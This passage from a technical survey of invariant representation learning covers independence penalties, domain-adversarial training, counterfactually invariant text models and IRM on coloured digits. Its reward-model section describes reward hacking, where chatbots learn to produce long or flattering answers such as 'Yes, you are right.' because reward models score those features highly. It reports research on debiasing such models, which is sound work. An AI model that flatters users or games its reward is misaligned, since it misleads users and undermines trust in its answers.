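where false alarms and missed cases are shares of all patients. The error rate is the sum of the same two quantities, so it is at least as large as the gap between p and the disease rate. For the two hospitals together,

sum of the two error rates ≥ |p − 0.1| + |0.5 − p| ≥ 0.4.

The error rates therefore add up to at least 40 percentage points, however good the images and the classifier are, so at least one hospital has an error rate of 20% or more. Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, prove this bound for groups of people, where the marginal condition is demographic parity. They also point out that the pooled error can hide a high error rate in one group. For example, if one patient in 20 attends the 50% hospital, a classifier that is wrong about 40% of patients there and makes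 no errors at the other hospital has a pooled error of 2%.

Training rarely achieves exact independence. If the shares of patients predicted to be ill differ by δ between the hospitals, the same argument gives a minimum of 0.4 − δ. A weaker penalty can therefore reduce accuracy by less.

A representation that uses only the content part cannot reach the minimum total error of 40 points. Suppose C records only whether the patient is ill. Any function of C that distinguishes ill from healthy patients has different distributions at the two hospitals, so only a constant satisfies the marginal condition. The best constant classifier calls everyone healthy, and its error rates of 10% and 50% add up to 60 points. A classifier could reach 40 by finding every ill patient at the 10% hospital but only one in five at the other, but this requires information about which hospital the image came from, such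 as the stain. The marginal penalty can therefore favour a representation that uses the style part over one that ignores it.

The marginal condition also conflicts with the sufficiency condition here. If a representation satisfied both, then

P(Y = y | E = e) = Σᵣ P(Y = y | φ(X) = r) × P(φ(X) = r) = P(Y = y),

and the disease rates would be equal. When they are unequal, at least some values of a marginally independent representation must indicate different risks of disease at different hospitals.

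### Matching distributions with opposite labels

The marginal condition can also fail when the disease rates are equal. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues, 2019) shows this with an example whose input is a single number x. The paper studies domain adaptation, where a developer uses labelled data from a source environment and unlabelled data from a target environment to build a classifier that works on the target.

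In the source, x is uniform between −1 and 0, and the label is 1 when x is above −½. In the target, x is uniform between 1 and 2, and the label is 1 when x is below 1½. Half the examples in each environment have label 1, and the rule "1 if x lies between −½ and 1½" labels every example correctly in both.

Now let the representation add 1 to every source value and subtract 1 from every target value. It is uniform between 0 and 1 in both environments, so it satisfies the marginal condition exactly. But label 1 belongs to the upper half of the interval in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any prediction at a given point is right in one environment and wrong in the other, so a classifier's two error rates add up to 1, and a classifier with no errors on the source is wrong about every target example.

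The label-conditional condition excludes this representation, as it did the earlier one that combined crowded nuclei with stain.

Zhao and colleagues also prove a general lower bound:

source error + target error ≥ ½ × (d(labels) − d(representations))²

Here d is the Jensen–Shannon distance between the source and target distributions, which runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. The bound applies when d(labels) is at least as large as d(representations). The proof uses three properties of d:

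1. Within one environment, the distance between the true and the predicted labels is at most the square root of the error rate.
2. The distance between the predictions in the two environments is at most the distance between the representations, because a classifier cannot add information about the environment.
3. By the triangle inequality, d(labels) is therefore at most d(representations) + √(source error) + √(target error). Rearranging gives the bound.

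For disease rates of 10% and 50% and a perfectly aligned representation, the bound is only about 7 percentage points, compared with 40 from the simpler argument. In the interval example the bound is zero, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that it is not always tight. The bound adds a direct link between the error and how closely the representations match, which training controls.

### Domain-adversarial training and its successor

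Domain-adversarial training, described in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks* (Ganin et al., 2015), prompted much of this work. It trains three networks together: an encoder that computes φ(X), a label predictor that predicts the class from φ(X), and a discriminator that predicts the environment from φ(X). Each training step improves the discriminator's predictions. The step also computes a gradient showing which changes to φ(X) would make the environment easier to predict. A "gradient reversal layer" multiplies this gradient by −1 before it reaches the encoder, which pushes the encoder to make the environment harder to predict. If even the best possible discriminator can do no better than chance, φ(X) satisfies the marginal condition.

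*Deep Domain Generalization via Conditional Invariant Adversarial Networks* (Li, Tian and colleagues, 2018) introduced a class-conditional version, which aims to match the distributions of representations within each class. Li and colleagues expect this to align the joint distributions of representations and labels, as long as the classes in the target data are not severely unbalanced.

Both methods are now mainly baselines. For example, *EmoPhone* (2026), a data set for recognising emotions from phones and wearable devices, uses domain-adversarial training as the standard adversarial baseline.

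Zhao and colleagues tested the original method on three collections of handwritten and photographed digits whose class shares differ. Accuracy on the target rose for fewer than ten iterations and then gradually declined, while accuracy on the source training data kept improving. This fits the theory that closer alignment forces errors when class shares differ, although overfitting to the source could produce a similar curve.

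Neither version has consistently outperformed plain training in tests on environments not used in training. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists results from a 2021 benchmark on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Plain training reached 85.5% accuracy, the marginal version 83.7% and the class-conditional version 82.6%. On the larger DomainNet collection, plain training reached 40.9% and both adversarial versions 38.3%, according to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025). In a more recent rerun, reported in *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026), the class-conditional version roughly matched plain training, with 66.7% against 67.1% on OfficeHome and 48.9% against 49.0% on TerraIncognita.

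The class-conditional version's theoretical advantage therefore does not appear in these benchmarks. But they are a weak test of it, because environments such as photographs and sketches differ mainly in appearance, and nobody deliberately varied the class shares.

Gradient reversal has done somewhat better on data that combine video, sound and other signals. Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 7,402 networks under uniform conditions for *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* One method, JAT, applies gradient reversal to each signal and to their combination. It improved average accuracy over plain training by 0.5 to 4.1 percentage points on three kinds of task. But on motor faults it reached only 70.9%, while a model trained on the target data reached 99.9%. Dong and colleagues conclude that the specialised methods they tested, including JAT, offer only marginal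 gains over plain training.

Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Why Domain Generalization Fail?* that a model can work everywhere only if its representation keeps all the information in the content part, and that a penalty aligning a few training environments may remove some of it. Combining several models, or averaging one model's weights from different points in training, tends to preserve this information and has outperformed plain training by a large margin.

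The best recent result on the Camelyon17 tissue images also comes from a different approach. *PhaseAT* (2026) trains a network to give stable predictions when the phase of an image's Fourier transform changes. Its average accuracy on unseen hospitals was 85.7%, versus 77.9% for plain training and 81–82% for other recent methods.

### Error rates that carry over

The label-conditional condition does not impose a minimum error. If φ(X) ⊥ E | Y, any classifier that uses only φ(X) misses the same share of ill patients at every hospital, and raises false alarms for the same share of healthy ones. Suppose it misses 5% of ill patients and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones. Its total error is

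disease rate × 5% + (1 − disease rate) × 10%,

which is 9.5% at the hospital where 10% of patients are ill and 7.5% where 50% are. These add up to 17 points, compared with at least 40 under the marginal condition.

The two class-wise rates also apply at a new hospital if φ(X) has the same distribution within each class there. The developer can then predict the total error from these rates and the new hospital's disease rate, without labelled images from that hospital. Training cannot guarantee that the distributions will match, because the penalty compares only the training hospitals.

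Tachet des Combes, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, prove a version that allows for imperfect alignment. ("Generalized label shift" is their name for the label-conditional condition.) For k classes,

|source error − target error| ≤ D × B + 2(k − 1) × Δ

where D adds up the differences in class shares, B is the highest error rate for any class in the source, and Δ is the largest difference between the environments in how often the classifier mistakes one class for another. When the condition holds exactly, Δ is zero. In the example D is 0.8 and B is 10%, so the total errors can differ by at most 8 points. They actually differ by 2.

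### Resetting the decision threshold

Stable error rates do not guarantee good decisions. At the hospital where 10% of patients are ill, calling everyone healthy would give an error rate of 10%, hardly worse than the classifier's 9.5%. Almost half of the patients the classifier flags as ill there are healthy, compared with about one in ten at the other hospital. Zhao and Gordon cite a theorem by Chouldechova showing that if disease rates differ between two groups, an imperfect yes-or-no classifier with the same class-wise error rates in both cannot make equally reliable predictions in both.

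Bayes' rule explains why the best threshold changes:

odds of disease given φ(X) = r: [P(r | ill) / P(r | healthy)] × [disease rate / (1 − disease rate)]

Under the label-conditional condition, the first factor is the same at every hospital, but the second is not. Suppose a model trained where half the patients are ill gives a patient an 80% chance of disease, or odds of 4 to 1. At a hospital where only 10% are ill, the second factor is 1/9 instead of 1, so the same image gives odds of 4 to 9, or a 31% chance. If missed cases and false alarms are equally bad, the threshold on the original score should rise from 50% to 90% there.

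Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied this problem in 30 medical image classification tasks. They tuned decision thresholds on balanced data and then made one class up to ten times as common as another. The tuned thresholds no longer gave the best decisions. Recalibrating the models with the new class shares reduced the average penalty for errors by 25%. Recalibration needs no labelled images from the new hospital, but it does need an estimate of the disease rate there, and it assumes that the disease causes the appearance of the image. Only one of 53 studies that used the same data sets explicitly mentioned recalibration. A later paper on the same 30 tasks, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), reports that the data themselves can provide reliable estimates of the class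 shares.

Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, reach a similar conclusion for representations. If the selection of training data depends only on the label, the environment and chance, the relation between representation and label can change by no more than the shift in class shares plus the representation's remaining dependence on the environment within classes. A label-conditional penalty reduces that dependence, and reweighting can correct for the shift in class shares if the new shares are available.

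For very rare diseases, resetting the threshold may not be enough. Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026), in *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, report on a competition to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the lower gullet. They scored the systems on 100 normal images for every abnormal one. Several systems separated the two classes well, but when the threshold was low enough to catch 90% of abnormal images, most alarms from most systems were false. At this ratio, the classifier with 5% missed cases and 10% false alarms would also be wrong most of the time it raised an alarm, with only about 9% of its alarms correct.

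### Reweighting by class share

In domain adaptation the target data have no labels, so a developer cannot compute the label-conditional penalty. Tachet des Combes and colleagues try to repair marginal alignment instead. They give each source example with label y the weight

w(y) = P(Y = y in the target) / P(Y = y in the source)

and align the target with the weighted source. If half the source patients and 10% of the target patients are ill, each ill source patient counts 0.2 times and each healthy one 1.8 times. Crowded nuclei, at the earlier rates of 90% in ill patients and 10% in healthy ones, appear in 50% of source images and 18% of target images. In the weighted source the figure is also 18%, so marginal alignment no longer penalises a representation that records them.

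The target's class shares are unknown, but the classifier's predictions can reveal them. Suppose the classifier finds 95% of ill patients in the source and raises false alarms for 10% of healthy ones, and it flags 18.5% of target patients. If the class-wise rates carry over, the target's disease rate π must satisfy

0.95π + 0.10(1 − π) = 0.185,

which gives π = 10%. With more classes, this becomes a system of equations, which Tachet des Combes and colleagues solve approximately after each pass through the data.

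They added these weights to domain-adversarial training and tested the result on digits and on VisDA, where the source images are synthetic and the target images are real. To make the class shares more unequal, they also ran versions that kept only 30% of the source images from half the classes. The table gives target accuracy in per cent.

| Data | No adaptation | Domain-adversarial | With estimated weights | With true weights |
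|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 77.2 | 93.2 | 94.9 | 95.3 |
| Digits, unequal shares | 75.7 | 83.2 | 92.5 | 94.5 |
| VisDA | 48.4 | 61.9 | 63.5 | 64.2 |
| VisDA, unequal shares | 49.0 | 52.9 | 60.2 | 62.1 |

On VisDA, the benefit of ordinary domain-adversarial training fell from 13.5 points to 3.8 when the class shares became more unequal, and reweighting recovered most of the loss. Reweighting also helped in all 100 further digit tasks, and it helped more when the class shares differed more. These results are much clearer evidence than the general benchmarks that unequal class shares harm marginal alignment, because the experimenters changed the shares directly. The accuracies are somewhat optimistic, since each is the highest that a run reached on the test data during training.

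The method is partly circular, because estimating the weights assumes that the label-conditional condition already holds, while training needs the weights to achieve it. In the digit experiments, the estimated weights approached the true ones but did not quite reach them. *Accelerated Dynamic Importance Weighting with Versatile Divergence-Minimizing Estimators* (2026) notes that researchers usually evaluate importance weighting under controlled shifts, where they can estimate the weights reliably, so it may work less well elsewhere.

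Even perfect weights do not guarantee the label-conditional condition. In the interval example, each class has the same share in both environments, so every weight is 1 and reweighting changes nothing. Tachet des Combes and colleagues prove that weighted alignment does imply the condition if each class occupies its own region of the representation space and keeps that region in both environments. The interval example fails this requirement because the two classes swap regions between environments, which cannot be detected from unlabelled target data. A developer with labels from every training hospital would notice the swap and can apply the label-conditional penalty directly.

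## Product reviews with a confounded or selected label

In the hospital examples, the disease causes the image's appearance, so conditioning on the label blocks every path between content and hospital. When the input causes the label instead, conditioning on the label can open a path. Veitch and colleagues analyze this for text. Their method needs only one environment, such as a single shopping website, as long as the data include the nuisance factor Z or a stand-in for it.

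### Two tasks on the same reviews

Customers who read an Amazon review of a pair of shoes may vote it helpful. One could train a model to predict from the text whether the review gets many helpful votes. Readers vote after reading, so the text causes the label and the data are causal-direction. One could also train a model to predict from the text whether the product has the category tag "Clothing". The product determines what the reviewer writes, so the label causes the text and the data are anti-causal.

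In both tasks Z is the reviewer's sentiment, for which the star rating serves as a stand-in. The developer wants a model whose prediction stays the same if "Great shoes!" becomes "Bad shoes!". The content part C is whatever sentiment does not affect, such as the statement that the soles are leather. Veitch and colleagues divide the style part in two, according to whether it has a causal link to the label:

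- S₁ has such a link. For example, an enthusiastic customer may write a longer review, which readers find more helpful.
- S₂ has none. The choice between "great" and "bad" may be an example, if readers do not care about it.

For the category task, the graph is Y → C, Y → S₁ ← Z and Z → S₂, plus a link between Y and Z due to confounding or selection. As with the tumour images, every path from C to Z starts with C ← Y, so conditioning on Y blocks them all, and an invariant representation satisfies φ(X) ⊥ Z | Y.

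For the helpfulness task the first arrow is reversed. The graph is C → Y, Z → S₁ → Y and Z → S₂, and every path from C to Z starts with C → Y. Whether Y is a collider depends on the next arrow:

| Path | Source of the path | Conditioning on nothing | Conditioning on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| C → Y ← U → Z | confounding | blocked by the collider Y | open |
| C → Y ← S₁ ← Z | sentiment affects votes through the text | blocked by the collider Y | open |
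| C → Y → inclusion ← Z | selection | open | blocked by Y |

The third path is open because anyone who uses the data conditions on inclusion. Inclusion is also an effect of the label Y, so selection partly opens the first two paths even if no one conditions on Y.

### Confounding

With confounding and no selection, the table gives C ⊥ Z, and an invariant representation satisfies the marginal condition. C and Z would no longer be independent after conditioning on the label.

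Suppose half of the reviews are about books and half are about shoes (U = 1 for books). Book reviews are always positive and shoe reviews always negative, so Z = U. Half of the reviews of each kind compare the product with a rival (C = 1), so the four combinations of C and U are equally common. Readers find a review helpful if it contains a comparison or is about a book, so Y = C or U.

- Overall, 50% of positive reviews and 50% of negative ones contain a comparison.
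- Among helpful reviews, the figures are 50% for positive reviews and 100% for negative ones. A negative review has no other way of being helpful here.

A representation that records only whether a review contains a comparison is invariant to sentiment but violates the label-conditional condition. A representation that depends on sentiment can satisfy it. Let φ(X) be 1 if the review contains a comparison or is positive, and 0 otherwise. Then φ is 1 for every helpful review and 0 for every unhelpful one, so the label-conditional penalty is zero. It also predicts the label perfectly, whereas the comparison alone misclassifies a quarter of the reviews. Training with this penalty would therefore select φ. On a site where shoes get the positive reviews and books the negative ones, φ would misclassify half of the reviews, while the comparison alone would still misclassify a quarter.

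The marginal penalty rules this representation out, because it equals 1 for all positive reviews but only half of the negative ones.

### Selection

Now suppose that sentiment is related to helpfulness only through selection. There are 800 positive and 800 negative reviews, and half of each contain a comparison. Readers find 75% of the reviews with a comparison helpful and 25% of those without one. The site then hides three quarters of the reviews that are both negative and unhelpful.

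- Among the reviews still visible, 50% of the positive ones contain a comparison (400 of 800) and 65% of the negative ones (325 of 500).
- Among helpful reviews, the figure is 75% for either tone, and among unhelpful reviews it is 25% for either tone.

So the marginal condition fails and the label-conditional condition holds, which is the reverse of the confounded case.

This result holds only if there is no path through S₁, because conditioning on Y would open it. Veitch and colleagues assume that the association between Z and Y is "purely spurious", which they define as Y ⊥ X | C, Z. This means that once the content part and the sentiment are known, the rest of the text doesn't help predict the vote. The assumption usually fails if enthusiasm makes reviews longer and readers reward length, because two equally enthusiastic reviews can differ in length and get different votes.

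However, the formula does not rule out one case. Suppose all positive reviews are long, all negative ones are short, and readers find a review helpful if it is long or contains a comparison. Length adds no information once sentiment is known, so the formula holds even though length affects the vote. The numbers are the same as in the confounding example, with length replacing books, and the label-conditional condition fails. The theorem therefore needs the stronger assumption that no part of the text that sentiment changes affects the vote. The formula implies this assumption if the distribution is faithful to the graph, but here it is not, because sentiment completely determines length.

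### Confounding and selection together

If the helpfulness data are both confounded and selected, neither condition holds. In the confounding example, suppose the site hides half of the unhelpful reviews, all of which are negative and contain no comparison. Comparisons then appear in 50% of the visible positive reviews and 67% of the visible negative ones, so the marginal condition fails. Among helpful reviews the figures are still 50% and 100%, so the label-conditional condition fails too. Either penalty would push the model away from using comparisons, the only feature of the text worth keeping.

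Altogether, the theorem and this last case give the following conditions for a representation that is invariant to Z:

| Task | Link between Z and Y | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Category (anti-causal) | confounding, selection or both | φ(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
| Helpfulness (causal-direction) | confounding only | φ(X) ⊥ Z |
| Helpfulness (causal-direction) | selection only, purely spurious | φ(X) ⊥ Z given Y |
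| Helpfulness (causal-direction) | confounding and selection | neither |

The graphs leave out any common cause of content and sentiment, which Veitch and colleagues name as their main limitation. Their example of a confounder is product type, which they suggest affects both sentiment and votes. But product type surely affects content as well, since book reviews discuss plots and shoe reviews discuss soles. This adds the path C ← U → Z, which conditioning on the label cannot block. Enforcing either condition then removes some of the content along with the sentiment.

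### Experiments with BERT

Veitch and colleagues tested the theorem by training BERT, a 2018 language model, with each penalty at weights λ from 0 to 128. They applied the MMD to the model's log probabilities, so φ(X) here is the model's output rather than a hidden layer. Each batch had 1,024 examples, which left enough in every group for the label-conditional penalty.

The first experiment used reviews of clothing, shoes and jewellery, with an artificial nuisance factor Z set by a coin toss for each review. If Z was 1, "the" and "and" were changed to "thexxxxx" and "andxxxxx", and otherwise to "theyyyyy" and "andyyyyy". The label Y was whether the review gave four or five stars. The problem was treated as anti-causal, on the grounds that customers write the text to explain their score. The reviews were then resampled so that Y and Z agreed in only 30% of them, which made the endings help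 to predict the score. Because the endings are artificial, swapping them gives exact counterfactuals.

The swap changed the predicted label for 1.4% of reviews with the label-conditional penalty, which matches the graph, and for 2.8% at best with the marginal penalty. A large marginal penalty could also make the model insensitive to the endings, but it greatly reduced accuracy on unaltered reviews. This is expected because the marginal condition here also penalises information about the score.

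The next experiment used the two tasks from the start of this section, with the star rating as Z. There were about 58,000 training reviews for helpfulness and 158,000 for category. Natural counterfactuals are unavailable, so Veitch and colleagues approximated them by swapping positive and negative adjectives. In each task, the matching penalty made predictions less sensitive to the swap. In the category task, the marginal penalty made the model more sensitive than training with no penalty did.

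Veitch and colleagues created the association between sentiment and helpfulness by counting a review as helpful if its number of votes exceeded a threshold that differed by sentiment. This gives an arrow Z → Y instead of a common cause, but the label is still a collider on the path C → Y ← Z, so the marginal condition is still the right one. They also dropped some reviews with no votes, which is a form of selection. If sentiment affects votes through the text, the marginal condition holds only approximately in these data.

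They then tested the same models on reviews with a different association between sentiment and label. The two agreed in 30% of training cases, and the share rose as high as 80% in the test sets. Models without a penalty became much less accurate as the share rose, and fell below chance for helpfulness. Models with the matching penalty lost less accuracy, but they were somewhat less accurate on data like the training data, where sentiment is a useful clue.

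The last data set, MNLI, consists of pairs of sentences. The label records whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Annotators wrote the second sentence to fit a given label, so the data are anti-causal. They often used words such as "not" to write a contradiction, and a model can learn to predict contradiction from these words. Veitch and colleagues defined Z as whether such a word is present, and measured accuracy separately for each combination of label and Z. The label-conditional penalty greatly improved accuracy in the worst group and reduced overall accuracy only slightly. The marginal penalty did not improve on plain training. When λ was too large, the model predicted the same label for every pair, and accuracy in the worst group fell to zero.

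These results support the claim that the penalty should match the graph, though most of the evidence comes from associations that the experimenters created or strengthened. The adjective swaps also test only one way sentiment affects a text.

### Which changes the invariant predictor survives

By a second theorem, the best invariant predictor in the training data is also the best invariant predictor in new data if the new data follow the same causal graph and contain the same share of each label. The distribution of the confounder and the selection rule may change. For example, books may be rare in training and common later, or the training set may contain only films with at least 100 reviews while the model has to rate all films.

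With squared error or cross-entropy loss, the best invariant predictor is P(Y | C), the probability of the label given the content part, so the proof has to show that this probability stays the same. For anti-causal data, Bayes' rule makes it proportional to P(C | Y) × P(Y). P(C | Y) does not change because C is independent of the confounder and of selection given the label, and P(Y) is assumed not to change. The same argument works for causal-direction data with selection and a purely spurious association.

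Causal-direction data with confounding need one more assumption, because the confounder may change how the content affects the label. Suppose that half of the reviews of each product are technical, that camera buyers find only technical reviews helpful, and that toy buyers find only non-technical ones helpful. If 90% of the training reviews are about cameras, a model that predicts "helpful" only for technical reviews is right 90% of the time. If 10% of the new reviews are about cameras, it is right 10% of the time. Half of the reviews are helpful in both data sets, so comparing the shares of the labels would not reveal the change.

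Veitch and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the effects of content and confounder add up:

Y = g(C) + h(U) + noise, where the noise averages zero for every value of C.

Since C and U are independent, the expected label given C is then g(C) plus the average of h(U). This average cannot change, because neither the share of each label nor the distribution of C changes. If the confounder has only two values, such as books and shoes, and books earn more votes, then fixing the share of helpful reviews also fixes the share of books, so the confounder's distribution cannot shift. The theorem is therefore informative only when the confounder has three or more values, for instance if several kinds of product earn equally many votes but attract different sentiments.

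It also compares invariant predictors only with each other. A predictor that uses S₁ can outperform them in every environment, for example when readers everywhere value the length that comes with enthusiasm. If the association is purely spurious and no value of Z occurs with only one label, the best invariant predictor also has the best worst-case performance across all permitted changes.

### Why the nuisance factor is not an environment label

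The conditions in this section look like the earlier ones with Z in place of E, but Z and E stand for different things. In the review data, E would be the website, which is the same for every review, while Z is whether the review is positive or negative, and both kinds occur. Invariance to Z means that a review would get the same prediction if its writer had been less pleased, which is unrelated to where the review appeared.

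The two can lead to the same formula. Suppose websites differ only in the products they sell, so E affects the confounder U, which affects both sentiment and label. In anti-causal data, conditioning on the label blocks the path C ← Y ← U ← E. This gives C ⊥ E | Y, which has the same form as C ⊥ Z | Y. Veitch and colleagues call this match essentially a coincidence.

In other cases, a representation can satisfy one of the two conditions but not the other. One website may ask customers to compare the product with a rival, which adds an arrow E → C. Comparisons can still be unrelated to sentiment within each website, so a representation that records them is a good one, but a penalty on dependence on the website would remove it. Now suppose that every website has the same share of each class and, within each class, the same distribution of sentiment. A representation that records only sentiment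 is then independent of the website, both overall and within each class, so using the website in place of Z would give no protection against the nuisance factor.

### Reward models and the preference for long answers

Since 2025, developers have applied these penalties to chatbot training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, raters compare two responses to the same prompt. A reward model learns to give the preferred response a higher score, and developers then train the chatbot to earn high scores. If raters tend to choose long or flattering responses, the reward model may learn to reward length and flattery, and the chatbot will learn to write longer or more flattering responses.

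Raters read the responses before they choose, so these are causal-direction data. In *Beyond Reward Hacking*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) draw a graph in which the nuisance factor also has a direct arrow to the rater's choice. The path C → Y ← Z has a collider at the choice, so they impose the marginal condition. For length, they sort responses into bins and penalize the sum of the MMDs between the scores in each pair of bins. They also try applying the penalty separately to chosen and rejected responses, which is the label-conditional condition, but their graph does not support this. If raters favour length, a short response has to be better in other ways to win, so among chosen responses the short ones have better content.

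But the label-conditional version did much better on flattery. Wang and colleagues took questions with a correct and an incorrect answer, and put "Yes, you are right." in front of 80% of the chosen answers and 20% of the rejected ones. After training, they sampled 50 responses to each test prompt. All 50 contained the phrase for 92.7% of prompts with an ordinary reward model, 62.6% with the marginal penalty and 19.8% with the label-conditional one.

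This result follows from how they made the data. They added the phrase after the choice and based on it, so the arrow runs from the label to the nuisance factor, C → Y → Z, and conditioning on the label blocks the path. Of the answers with the phrase, 80% were correct, compared with 20% of those without it. The marginal penalty therefore penalises the reward model for distinguishing correct answers from incorrect ones. The experiment confirms that the penalty should match the process that generated the data, but the process here differs from the one in the paper's graph, in which raters respond to flattery.

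Neither version was consistently better. In a film-review task where the positive training examples all mentioned a particular concept, such as the music, the label-conditional version reduced reliance on the concept most. But its average accuracy was only about 59%, compared with 74% for the ordinary reward model and 88% for the marginal version. The marginal version also had the lowest average score for discrimination by gender, race and age, at 0.058, compared with 0.084 for the label-conditional version and 0.121 for the ordinary model. For length, both versions gave better results than an ordinary reward model with a fixed length penalty.

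Later methods measure dependence in other ways. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) subtract the rejected response's representation from the chosen one's and train a small network to predict from the difference which response is longer. They train the reward model to make this prediction harder. Comparing responses to the same prompt avoids the path C ← prompt → Z, which arises because some questions need both longer answers and different content. But they always subtract in the same order, so every pair enters the penalty with the same label. This makes the penalty in effect label-conditional, which is the wrong condition if length influences raters.

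The correlation between score and length fell only from 0.533 to 0.468. Chatbots trained with the new reward model still gave shorter answers and did better on average across nine benchmarks. One chatbot's answers averaged 679 tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 754. The MMD penalty of Wang and colleagues compares responses of different lengths. It does not force the scores of chosen and rejected responses together, which is Li and colleagues' reason for calling an MMD penalty too restrictive.

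Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, apply the marginal condition by first learning a representation that is independent of the nuisance factor and then training the reward model on it. In tests that varied the association between the nuisance factor and the label, the lowest accuracy on flattery was 0.63 for their method, 0.54 for the MMD penalty and 0.47 for an ordinary reward model. On the concept task, the lowest accuracies were 0.60, 0.34 and 0.31. The paper defines the content to keep as whatever is statistically independent of the nuisance factor, and so treats independence as the same thing as the absence of a causal effect. In selected data, this definition would discard good content.

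These methods require the developer to name the nuisance factors in advance. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid this by splitting the representation into a part that determines the score and a part that does not. Gradient reversal removes information about raters' preferences from the unused part. The paper states the marginal condition as its goal, but this training does not enforce it. If raters prefer long answers, length predicts their choices, so the adversary removes length from the unused part, but nothing keeps it out of the part that determines the score. The method still reduced the influence of flattery. When a flattering phrase contaminated the data, accuracy fell by 1.7 percentage points, compared with 11.4 for an ordinary reward model.

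### When raters really value the nuisance factor

All of this assumes that length should not matter. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), length had more weight in people's ratings of AI responses than any other feature. In written comments, 24% of participants asked at least once for longer or more detailed answers, and 7% for shorter ones. So people probably prefer longer answers partly because of what those answers contain.

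In the graph this is the path Z → S₁ → Y. Suppose that 60% of long answers and 20% of short ones include a worked example, and that raters like worked examples. A representation that records them violates the marginal condition, so the penalty discourages it. The graph still implies the condition for anything computed from C alone, and the penalty still pushes towards invariance to length, but this invariance discards something people want. The label-conditional version does not fix this, because conditioning on the choice opens the path through S₁.

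Preference data alone cannot settle which part of the effect is legitimate. Ng and colleagues prove that one can identify the content part without a record of the nuisance factor if raters have different biases and share only their legitimate criteria. But they point out that a spurious factor that every rater uses would look exactly like a legitimate one. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) also note in *Reward Bias Substitution* that preference data alone do not fully identify which features are spurious.

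*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports length-related biases in every reward model it evaluates, but their direction and strength differ between models. On mathematics problems, the ordinary reward models that Yang and colleagues tested gave longer answers lower scores. A fixed deduction per word would worsen that bias, whereas an independence penalty requires no assumption about its direction.

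Removing one nuisance factor can also strengthen another. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model with a deduction for length. Its answers became shorter, but also more confident in tone and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Without the deduction, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. They used a deduction rather than an independence penalty, but requiring φ(X) ⊥ Z for length would not control for confidence either. None of the 30 published works they surveyed on reducing such biases reported enough evidence to rule out this kind of substitution.

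For some factors, such as gender, a developer can write the counterfactual text directly by changing "she" to "he". This is harder for length, because it is hard to say what a given response would have been at half the length. *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization* (2026) constrains reward models with demographic parity, equalised odds or counterfactual fairness. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) use about 2,500 pairs of prompts that differ only in the race or gender mentioned. They label each pair by whether the difference matters for a correct answer, following a policy developed with domain experts, and train for invariance only on the pairs where it does not matter.

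For those pairs of prompts, Demir and colleagues want the chatbot's responses to receive the same average reward under either prompt. Scores for two different prompts are not directly comparable, because adding a constant to every score for one prompt would not change the reward model's training loss. They therefore change the demographic words in one set of responses and score both sets under the same prompt. Requiring equal average rewards is much weaker than requiring identical responses, so the chatbot can still phrase its answers differently. They report that ordinary reinforcement learning increased the differences in quality between groups, and that their method reduced them without lowering overall quality. The chatbot also still adapted its answers where race or gender was relevant.

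## Coloured digits: when the label must be independent of the environment

When the input causes the label, the marginal condition requires the content part to have the same distribution in every environment, but it often doesn't. Suppose a model predicts strokes from patients' blood pressure, and high blood pressure is more common at one hospital than at another. A representation that records blood pressure violates the marginal condition, but it is still useful at both hospitals if the risk of a stroke at any given blood pressure is the same at both. The sufficiency condition, Y ⊥ E | φ(X), requires only that this risk be the same, so the distribution of blood pressure can differ.

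### Shape and colour

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky et al., 2019) introduced the standard test problem for this condition, a set of handwritten digits in two colours. The label is "high" for the digits 5 to 9 and "low" for 0 to 4, but a random quarter of the labels are wrong. A model that reads every digit correctly therefore agrees with the label 75% of the time. Images labelled high are red and those labelled low are green, except that the colours are swapped for 10% of the images in one training environment and 20% in the other. In the test environment the colours are swapped for 90% of the images, so the link between colour and label reverses.

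The digit's shape is the content C, and its colour is the style S. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (Kamath, Tangella and colleagues, 2021) reduces each image to these two features, each with two values, and makes exactly half the labels high.

| | First training environment | Second training environment | Test environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red images, out of all images | 50% | 50% | 50% |
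| Red images, out of those with a high label | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| High labels, out of red images | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| High labels, out of images of high digits | 75% | 75% | 75% |

Shape satisfies the sufficiency condition, but colour does not. Colour satisfies the marginal condition, because half of the images are red in every environment. It also predicts the training labels better than shape does (85% against 75%), so a model trained with a marginal penalty could rely on colour alone and be right for only 10% of the test images. The label-conditional condition excludes colour, because the share of red images within each class changes between environments.

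Plain training on the real images gave an accuracy of 87.4% in the training environments and 17.1% in the test environment. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, gave 70.8% in the training environments and 66.9% in the test environment. A model trained on grey images, and so unable to use colour, reached 73.0% in the test environment.

### From sets of variables to a learned representation

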